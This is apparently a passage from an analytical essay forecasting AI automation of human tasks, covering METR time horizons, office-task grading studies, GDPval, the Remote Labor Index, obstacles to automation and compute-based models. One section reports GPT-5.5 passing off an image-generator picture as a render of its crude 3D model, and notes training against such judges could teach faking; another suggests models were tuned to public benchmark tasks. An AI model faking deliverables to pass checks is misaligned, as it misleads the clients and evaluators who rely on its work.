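The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. The constant *a* is larger for more capable agents, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(*a*/*b*).

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses task length because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

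METR published the first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the 50% horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, and four months is still the usual figure in late 2026. At that rate the horizon would grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

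The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. METR treats each human time as exact, although it may come from a handful of attempts and leaves out the people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, but at four months per doubling, that would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR used stronger testers for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

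Doubling the length of the tasks AI can do may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose almost as METR assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the past growth in horizons may have come from models passing through this easier range. The leading models are now well past it, so their recent doublings should be more comparable with one another.

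The newest horizons are much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has only estimated how long a human would take. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too conservative, despite the uncertainty in the measurements.

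METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they are closer to a manager's or an editor's daily work than fixing a bug is.

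The four-month pace may also be specific to work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies can train models on such problems by automatically rewarding correct answers. In other kinds of work, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range were a thousandfold, the weakest area would be ten doublings behind the strongest. If horizons grew at the same rate in every area, the weakest would reach a given horizon more than three years after the strongest at four months per doubling, and almost six years after it at seven.

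### The price of reliability

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success, and 27-minute tasks with 80% success, on its old set of tasks. (AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, opens with the first figure as 4 hours 50 minutes.) The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, a firm that needs 80% success on five-hour tasks has to wait about 14 months longer than one that accepts 50%.

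The newest models seem to have a smaller gap of 2.4 doublings, between horizons of three hours and 16 hours. But METR doesn't trust its measurements beyond 16 hours, so the true gap could well be larger.

The wait for 99% success would be much longer. Opus 4.5 loses about 0.41 in log-odds with each doubling of task length (1.39 ÷ 3.4). Going from 50% to 99% requires a gain of 4.60 in log-odds, which is about 11 doublings, or nearly four years. This is a long extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% ones.

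### Workers' grades on 6,000 tasks

Mertens and colleagues tested a much wider range of work than METR, and a wider range than the 44 occupations in GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI output with professionals' work. They had GPT-5 turn each O\*NET task into realistic examples of about 150 words that contained all the information needed. Five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each example in at most 700 words.

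A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation then confirmed that the example was realistic, graded the five answers and estimated how long the task would take a person. The workers didn't know that AI had written the answers. Grades ran from 1 to 9. A grade of 7 or more counted as success and meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data because of poor quality, and ended up with more than 60,000 grades. The median task would take a person two and three-quarter hours.

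They fitted the same kind of curve as METR, with time in minutes and logarithms to base 10:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time)

For a one-hour task, this gives log-odds of 0.54, or a 63% chance of success. For a ten-hour task, it gives 0.27, or 57%, so making a task ten times as long lowers AI's success rate by only six or seven percentage points.

Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve to METR's data and found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. The table shows how the success rate changes with task length under each slope, for an AI that succeeds half the time at some starting length. The last column uses the *p*ⁿ formula from the hotel-booking example for comparison.

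| Length of task | Slope −0.27 (MIT) | Slope −1.08 (METR) | One mistake ruins the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times as long | 43% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 100 times as long | 37% | 10% | practically 0% |

Even in METR's tests, AI handles long tasks much better than it would if each step carried a new risk of unrecoverable failure.

Newer models also improved in a rising-tide pattern. The whole curve moved up while its slope barely changed, from −0.27 for the leading models of 2023 and 2024 to −0.28 for those of 2025. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks. The curves for separate groups of occupations were also flat. In about half the groups, success fell by 3.5 to 9.7 points for a tenfold increase in task length, and in the rest the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero.

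### Seven years from 90% to 99%

The best models succeeded at 60% of tasks of about an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and at just over 70% five quarters later. The log-odds of success rose from 0.41 to 0.85, or about 0.35 a year. Mertens and colleagues project future success by assuming that log-odds keep rising at a constant rate. Applying this method to the rounded figures of 60% and 70% gives the following dates.

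| Success rate | Log-odds | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | second quarter of 2024 (measured) |
| 70% | 0.85 | third quarter of 2025 (measured) |
| 80% | 1.39 | early 2027 |
| 90% | 2.20 | mid-2029 |
| 95% | 2.94 | mid-2031 |
| 99% | 4.60 | early 2036 |

At the same rate of improvement, the success rate in the table rises ten percentage points in the first five quarters but takes nearly seven years to rise the last nine, from 90% to 99%. At high success rates, a gain of 0.35 a year halves the number of failures about every two years, and going from ten failures in 100 to one takes a little over three halvings. Of the three invented paths to 2035, this curve looks most like the early rise, although it shows how reliably AI does one set of tasks, not how many tasks it can do.

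Mertens and colleagues project a success rate of 88–97% in 2030 at the minimally sufficient standard, depending on the length of the task. The projection is 85–96% for work at least as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for better work than that. They think AI could have near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035. They don't define "near-perfect" with a number, but the rough calculation above gives about 98.5% at the start of 2035 for minimally sufficient work.

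The early dates in the table are much more reliable than the last one. If the models had reached 71% in 2025 instead of 70%, the projected date for 99% would be more than a year earlier. The choice of curve also affects the last date most. Mertens and colleagues got similar projections with another curve, the complementary log-log. If that curve is drawn through the same two points, it puts 90% about five months later and 99% about two years later, in 2038. Nobody has data from the top of the curve yet, so the choice between the two is largely a matter of convenience.

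The pace could change too. Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound because more computing power may become too expensive, algorithms may be improving more slowly and chips may be nearing physical limits. But the newest model in their study dates from August 2025. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a broad index of benchmarks since October 2025 as they did before. If the log-odds of success on office tasks sped up as much, AI would need about three and a half years to go from 90% to 99% success. Gains on a benchmark index may not carry over to office work, but calling the projections an upper bound now seems overconfident.

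### Why the doubling time misleads

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's four months for software because success rates in the office-work data fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in success rate produces a large gain in task length. The shorter doubling time therefore doesn't show that AI is improving faster at office work than at software.

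Doubling the length of a task adds 0.30 to its base-10 logarithm, so with a slope of −0.27 it lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27 × 0.30 = 0.081. A gain of 0.35 in log-odds a year therefore offsets 4.3 doublings, or one every 2.8 months, which is close to the published figure. With METR's slope, each doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.325, so the same gain offsets only one doubling every 11 months. If success rates hardly vary with task length, the doubling time could be extremely short even when those rates barely rise, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

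Measured in log-odds of success, AI is improving much faster on METR's tasks than on MIT's. METR's three doublings a year, each adding 0.325 to the log-odds, add about 0.98 a year, nearly three times the MIT figure. An AI that now succeeds at a task half the time would succeed 73% of the time a year later at METR's pace and 59% at MIT's. The two groups therefore disagree about speed as well as shape, although their doubling times suggest that improvement is faster on MIT's tasks.

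### Why the two groups disagree

Leaving out METR's shortest tasks, some of which take people only seconds, changes the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Mertens and colleagues examine this among several explanations because AI is almost certain to succeed at such short tasks, which could steepen the curve.

Errors in the reported task times could also flatten the MIT curve, because they blur the relation between task length and success. METR timed most of its tasks, whereas the workers in the MIT study estimated the times, nearly always after reading the AI's answers. But the median estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference between the two curves. That seems too much, since the differences between METR's testers correspond to a factor of about 2.3. Pooling many models doesn't explain the difference either, because nearly every model's own curve is flat.

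The researchers think the kind of work may matter more. Many of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have a single right result, and one mistake can spoil hours of work, whereas a memo with a weak paragraph is still usable. In their account, the slope reflects how fast the number of steps that must all go right grows with task length.

Occupation can't fully explain this, because computer and mathematical work had a slope of −0.29 in the MIT study, almost the same as other work. The format of the test seems a better explanation. Suppose a manager needs 20 hours to produce a staffing plan, 19 to interview ten team leaders and one to write it up. If the prompt already contains what the team leaders said, the AI does only the last hour of the task. When prompts remove most of the work from long tasks, AI's success will hardly depend on how long those tasks take people.

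OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a partial check using real work by agents inside the company. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the second group as twice as long as the first, the October figures imply a slope of about −1.5 per tenfold increase in length. This is steeper than METR's slope, and the tasks were not designed as a benchmark. The evidence is weak because there are only two groups of tasks, and the longer tasks may also have been of a different kind. Still, it suggests that the flat MIT curve describes short written answers better than it describes jobs in which an agent acts over many steps.

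The table puts the three sets of results side by side. The last two columns assume that log-odds keep rising at a constant rate.

| Results | Slope per tenfold length | Gain in log-odds per year | From 10% to 90% success | From 90% to 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | −0.27 | 0.35 | 12 years | 6.8 years |
| METR, doubling every four months | −1.08 | 0.98 | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
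| OpenAI, March to October 2026 | about −1.5 | about 2 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

"Crashing wave" is a strong term for METR's results if a task takes four and a half years to go from 10% to 90% success. That is faster than a gradual rise, but a programmer would probably notice the change coming. The OpenAI row fits the term better, though it is based on only seven months of the company's own estimates.

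Some evidence also suggests that progress is slower at high success rates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If success rises quickly from 13% to 35% but slowly around 80%, the assumption of steady gains in log-odds fails, and AI will take longer to get from 90% to 99% than the table suggests.

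There are two reasons to be cautious about Naam's larger claim, that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. First, METR's testers are new to the projects they work on, and a specialist who already knows a project might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, which is about seven or eight months of progress at four months per doubling. Second, the extrapolations start from a general index of AI ability, because METR has no reliable measurements for the newest models. The slow growth at 80% seems a more serious objection to the trend than the size of the gap.

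### From a success rate to a share of tasks

Mertens himself warns against reading 70% success as "AI can do 70% of tasks", according to Murray in *How will AI automation hit*. In the study, the AI received everything it needed to know, while in an office the information may be incomplete, hard to bring together or legally off limits. The prompts also left out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

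Success may be concentrated in some tasks, too. METR gives a breakdown for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in each group could hand over about a third of them, not half, and would gain little from having GPT-5 retry the ones it always failed. Such a breakdown isn't possible for the MIT study because each model answered each example only once.

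If the office tasks are split in a similar way, the average success rate could rise while AI keeps failing at one group of tasks. An AI that fails one time in ten at every task might reach 99% by becoming more careful. But if it always fails at the same tenth of tasks, it has to learn to do things it can't do at all, and we can't estimate how long that takes from the log-odds calculation.

Finally, only 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, or 63%, passed the study's screening, and many of those are only partly done in writing. Mertens and colleagues make no claim about the other 37%. AI could succeed every time at everything they tested and still be far from doing all human tasks.

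## Which tasks are expected to come last

The date when AI could do all human tasks depends on how long it takes to learn the few it keeps failing at. These may not be the ones people find hardest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, gives examples from tests on freelance work. In minutes, current models can produce digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, tasks a skilled professional does quickly.

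AI progress on office work is uneven too. According to Epoch AI, METR has found that time horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. A model that could handle a five-hour programming task would manage only web navigation tasks of three to eight minutes. When Epoch's article appeared in February 2026, both horizons were doubling about twice a year, which puts computer use roughly three years behind programming.

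### Moravec's observation

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers do well at things adults find hard, such as intelligence tests and draughts, and badly at things a one-year-old can do, such as seeing and moving around.

The usual explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain's methods for them are probably very efficient and hard to match. People have done mathematics and science for only a few thousand years, too short a time for evolution to have adapted the brain to them.

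In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch, Erdil (2025) uses this to predict the order in which AI will match people at different tasks. He expects AI to match people first where it has much more data to learn from than a person has and where the brain's methods are least refined. Scientific reasoning fits that description, so Erdil takes a need for scientific skill as a sign that AI will do a task early, although Eloundou and colleagues (2023) had concluded that this need makes a task resistant to language models.

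If 80,000 Hours is right that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, progress in mathematics has since fit Erdil's evolutionary argument. It is less clear why AI should find it so hard to copy an article from one website to another, since humans didn't evolve to use software like Google Docs either. The task may depend on sight and on keeping track of a goal, which evolution did shape. But an argument loose enough to cover this case doesn't help much with ranking office tasks.

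Even people who accept the argument disagree about which tasks will come last. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman discussed which cognitive tasks AI would take longest to master. One of them suggested fine motor control, keeping track of a strategic situation and pursuing a goal coherently. The other agreed about motor control and doubted the other two, but still expected some cognitive tasks to take longer than others.

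### How much of a job each test contains

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on a broad range of office work. It covers 44 occupations in which much of the work is digital, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager prepares a quotation for medical equipment from a price list. Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie.

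Models reached parity with the experts in about 19 months. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, won or tied only 13.7% of its comparisons with them, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models as approaching the experts. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%.

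The projects in *Remote Labor Index* cover much more of a job. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects by buying past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and adding some projects from elsewhere. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean was 28.9 hours and $633.

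An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must deliver the whole project. Human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent is credited with the project's original price only if it succeeds, so one that succeeded on all 240 projects would earn $143,991.

The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects in October 2025, which is six out of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.2% in February 2026. In July the Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 projects. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave the last figure as 16.1% in early July, but the lower one appears in later copies of the results.)

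*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, in which the agent must find what it needs among many irrelevant files.

| Test | Kind of work | Origin of the tasks | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | mostly research and writing, across 44 occupations | experts wrote them | 7 hours | 74% |
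| APEX-Agents | investment banking, consulting and corporate law | experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | real freelance projects | 29 hours | 4% |

### Why a model can score 74% on one test and 4% on another

The July results count against project length as an explanation for the low scores, though Brand and Burnham gave it as one reason. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models did no worse on long projects than on short ones. APEX-Agents also has the shortest tasks of the three tests, yet models score far lower on it than on GDPval.

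The kind of work probably matters more. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference between the tests to the content and context of their tasks. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which language models are good at. A freelance project may require a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of its features, all of which have to match. In the early attempts at Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 46% of the failures involved amateurish quality, 36% incomplete work and 15% inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

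Poor tools also held the first agents back. They had an hour per project and little of the right software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from these changes. But the three models in the July round used similar set-ups and still scored between 6.3% and 15.8%, so the model clearly matters as well. (Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because it costs more to run.)

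The GDPval scores may also overstate the models' abilities. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, wrote an extension of GDPval and kept the tasks private. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the private ones. Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five models listed, at 78.6%, and the highest private score, at 65.3%. The private tasks could be harder, and Mercor has an interest in showing a need for new tests. But a harder test alone wouldn't obviously move a model from last place to first, so developers may have tuned some models to tasks like the public ones.

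A newer model can do worse than an older one. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's version of GDPval, which means evaluators would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. But Astra did better than Sol at automating business workflows, and it took only about half as many steps per GDPval task, so its lower score may come from doing less work on each task rather than from a lack of ability.

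None of the three tests covers a whole job. The agent gets one set of instructions, asks no questions and submits its work once. Brand and Burnham think that even if AI got top scores, people would still plan the work, delegate it and check the results, much as programmers do now. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out physical work, projects that involve dealing with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These kinds of work are among the most likely to come last.

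### One researcher's job

The Epoch AI writer who tried to hand three pieces of work to AI used a stricter standard than any of these tests. The AI's first attempt had to be something the writer would use, except for the article, on which the writer gave about forty comments over two rounds of feedback.

The rebuilt web page worked, but many of its economic predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing. The article improved with comments but then developed new faults, and eventually the writer would rather have started from scratch. Both agents failed to move a finished article to two websites, a task that takes the writer about two hours. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at the web page task by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for the move.

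The writer's even-odds dates run from late 2027 to early 2029. The writer finds articles easier than web pages, but expects AI to take about a year longer to produce a good article than a good web page. Writing quality is hard to measure, so AI companies have trouble training for it. They also have less to gain from automating writing than software. The writer counts about 1.7 million US software engineering jobs at a median of $133,000 a year and 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, which makes total pay about nine times as high for software.

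The writer expects AI to take over large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029, leaving the writer with the work AI still does badly. For "a handful more years", the writer would manage several AIs, work around their odd weaknesses and do tasks that are hard to explain in a prompt. AI might be able to do most of this one job's tasks around 2028 and all of them in the early or mid-2030s. The writer also warns that people predict dates that are too early when they treat a job as "just" one activity and forecast when AI will be able to do it.

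### Physical work

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate all 18,796 O\*NET tasks by how much of each an AI agent could do in October 2026, and identify the obstacles. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, tasks that an agent could do at least in part made up 35.2% of task time, and those it could do completely made up 2.5%. These estimates depend heavily on the rater. The first figure would be 35.3% using one model's ratings alone and 51.4% using the other's. The researchers used the lower rating wherever the two disagreed. The pattern of obstacles is probably more reliable than the totals, although it is also based on the language models' judgements.

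The need for a body was the most common obstacle in manual and service work. It applied to 94% of the weighted tasks in elementary occupations, such as labouring and cleaning, and to 72% in service and sales.

Limited ability is part of the current obstacle. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, which would include most homes and building sites. Self-driving vehicles are the exception. They have reached mass deployment, and their early safety records are promising. Roads are complex, but they have lanes, signs and rules, and driving doesn't require picking anything up.

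Even if software makes robots capable enough, they must still be affordable and built in large numbers. In the 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman put AI that can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a person at 2034 and 2035, one with a 90% interval from 2027 to as late as 2050. One of them expected robots to take longer, because matching the labour of billions of people would require building billions of machines. Humanoid robots were also too expensive at the time. According to the podcast, the interest on the purchase price alone would exceed the minimum wage, and the robots worked less well than people. At the US federal minimum of about $15,000 a year and 10% interest, that implies a price above $150,000, so the comparison could soon be out of date as prices fall.

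The other speaker thought the delay might be short. Thousands of AI-run experiments in parallel could lead to cheaper designs, and AI could use a phone camera to guide an unskilled worker through a skilled repair long before a robot could do it. An apprentice with this help might do much of an electrician's work, which would change the trade but not bring forward the date when AI can do all tasks.

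Epoch's researchers estimate that only about 30% of US working time is spent on tasks that people could do entirely remotely. A forecast that AI will be able to do all *cognitive* tasks in 2035 could therefore be correct even if AI still can't do most work, measured by hours, because capable robots aren't ready.

### Work that needs months of context

In office work the most common obstacle was access. Between 64% and 74% of the weighted tasks, depending on the group of occupations, required systems, data or places that an agent wouldn't normally reach. Even a very capable agent can't reconcile accounts it can't open. To remove this obstacle, a firm mostly has to spend money on connecting its systems and tidying its records, and it has to accept the security risk.

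But some context isn't in any file. A manager who has worked with a client for a year knows which complaints are serious and which promises the firm has quietly dropped. The Epoch writer's AI had old articles to imitate but still lacked a sense of the writer's preferences. The writer expects AI that keeps learning on the job to help with this. If so, the obstacle is a missing ability, which the tests above hardly measure because the AI starts each task from nothing.

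APEX-Agents comes closest to testing knowledge of a firm, because it requires finding the right document in cluttered folders, but that is a small part of knowing a firm. Its low scores also partly reflect the choice of tasks.

### Results that are hard to check

When a task's results are hard to check, companies struggle to train AI on it and customers have to pay someone to inspect the work. The Remote Labor Index illustrates the training problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it gave four earlier models the same combined success rate as human evaluators did, 3.3%. The judge then gave two newer models much higher success rates than people did, 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

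One project shows how such a mistake can arise. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom and the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce the attractive picture. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, but today's agents are bad at operating that kind of software. Training an AI model against such a judge might well teach it to fake more pictures. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help measure progress.

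For these tasks, AI is limited first by ability and then by cost. A better way to judge the work would solve both problems for work on a bathroom. It would help less with business strategy or basic research, where the only real check may be to wait several years.

### Work for which people want a human

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño distinguish trust (a task depends on personal trust, care or persuasion) from accountability (a person has to perform the task or sign for it). Trust applied to about 50% of professionals' weighted tasks and accountability to 45%. For clerical workers the figures were 18% and 11%, which helps explain why clerical work had by far the largest share of tasks that an agent could do completely.

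The law determines who must be accountable for some tasks. A model can draft a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist has to sign it, and a legislature could change that rule within a year or leave it in place indefinitely. Trust is closer to a pure preference, so better AI may not affect it. A grieving family might still want a priest even if AI could comfort them just as well.

How long the preference for human workers lasts will depend partly on price. In the Epoch podcast, one speaker expected firms to want engineers to review AI's code. The other replied that firms without reviewers would charge less and customers wouldn't notice the difference. That seems right for code, because the customer sees only the product, but it is less convincing for a nurse or a teacher, whose presence is part of what people are paying for.

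Whether these tasks delay the date when AI can do all tasks depends on how "all tasks" is defined. The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) excludes work where being human is an advantage in itself, so AI could meet it while people still held millions of such jobs.

### Can we extrapolate to tasks AI can't do yet?

Erdil thinks trends are a good guide to how fast AI will improve at tasks it already does passably, but a poor guide to when it will be able to do tasks it can't yet do at all. He points to forecasters who assumed future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013 Frey and Osborne tied automation to a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

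Erdil's recent example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that under 5% of all US tasks would be automated within ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of tasks, by wages, that language models might affect, and assumed that 23% of those would be worth automating. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for "LLMs, but better" but far too low for whatever AI exists at the end of the ten years.

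The scores on the Remote Labor Index allow a small test of his view. The best score from October 2025 and the best one so far give different forecasts of when AI will complete half of the projects, depending on whether one extends a straight line or assumes steady gains in log-odds.

| Forecast made in | Straight line | Steady gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 2034 | around the end of 2027 |
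| July 2026 | 2028 | early 2027 |

Five months of new results moved the straight-line forecast by about six years and the log-odds forecast by less than one. Erdil is therefore right that straight lines mislead when scores are near zero, but a better curve might fix much of the problem. The 2027 dates themselves deserve little trust, because the February score rests on ten successful projects and the improved set-up makes the trend look steeper than it is. No curve helps with tasks at which AI has never succeeded, because log-odds are undefined at a success rate of zero, so Erdil's objection still holds for music transcription or household repairs.

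He suggests reasoning from the brain instead. By his estimates, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a person uses about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI companies can already afford that much computing, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person gets, so they lack only a learning method as good as the brain's.

Erdil assumes that finding one will take between the amount of computation AI developers have already used (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and an upper limit on the computation performed by all of evolution (10⁴⁵). He treats every factor of ten in that range as equally likely to be enough. The developers' total should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 to 19 factors of ten and gives a 16–20% chance of finding one by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the approach, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher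 because developers can make up for a worse method with more computation.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. With 10³⁵ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same method would give 33–60% before any discount. The result is also a probability of human-level AI in general, so we can't use it to predict whether plumbing or management will come last. Erdil mainly lists forecasters who expected too little of AI, but a fair test of extrapolation would also count those who expected too much.

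Still, the record gives some support to people who doubt that the tail will be long. Once AI began to make progress on GDPval, its score rose from 13.7% to 74% in about 19 months. The number of Remote Labor Index projects it completed rose from six to 38 in less than a year. If AI overcomes other obstacles as quickly, tasks at which it now succeeds one time in twenty may become routine within a few years.

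Driving is the best example of a long gap between early success and mass deployment. In 2005 several driverless cars completed a 132-mile course through the Mojave Desert, but mass deployment took roughly another 20 years. Success on a closed course was little evidence that a car could handle rain, roadworks and children running into the road, where a single failure can kill. The quick gains have come in digital work, where a failed attempt costs a few dollars and the agent can try again.

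## Models that derive the share of automated tasks from computing power

Erdil used computing power to estimate when AI might match people in general. Two well-known models use computing power to produce a whole automation curve, with dates for 20%, 50% and 100% of tasks. Tom Davidson built one in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Epoch AI released the other, GATE, in 2025. In both, the path to full automation depends heavily on the compute gap, a number for which there is little evidence.

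### From computing power to tasks

AI developers make models more capable by training them with more computing power and by finding better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform. If a developer uses four times as many operations as a year earlier, and its new algorithms need only a third as many operations to achieve the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

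Davidson and Epoch then assume that every task has a requirement, which is the effective compute a developer must use before AI can do the task. The share of tasks that AI can do in year *t* follows directly:

*f*(*t*) = share of tasks whose requirement is at most *C*(*t*)

Here *C*(*t*) is the effective compute available in that year. Suppose there are ten tasks and effective compute grows tenfold a year. If each task requires ten times as much compute as the one before, AI gains one task a year and the share of automated tasks rises in a straight line. If one task requires little compute and the other nine require similar, much larger amounts, AI can do only one task for years and then all ten almost at once. If nine tasks require little compute and the last requires a million times more, AI can soon do 90% of the tasks but needs another six years for the last one.

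The compute gap is the factor between the effective compute at which AI can do a first sizeable share of tasks, usually 20%, and the effective compute at which it can do all of them. With steady growth, the time to cross it is

years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

### Davidson's model

To estimate the computing needed to automate all tasks, both models start from a 2020 report by Cotra, who estimated how much it might take to train an AI to do what a human brain does. That report gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a later model of the same family. Davidson's central estimate for full automation is 10³⁶ operations with 2022 algorithms, a trillion times as many as Cotra thinks a human brain performs by age 30.

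Davidson weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if organisations would profit from using it and could make the necessary changes to their work within a year. The share therefore reflects some of the cost of adopting AI, but not the delay in adopting it.

In his central estimate, AI needs 100 times as much effective compute to go from being able to do 1% of cognitive tasks to 20%, and then 10,000 times as much to go from 20% to 100%. He based this on seven considerations, including how AI improves with size in different fields and how animals' behaviour varies with brain size.

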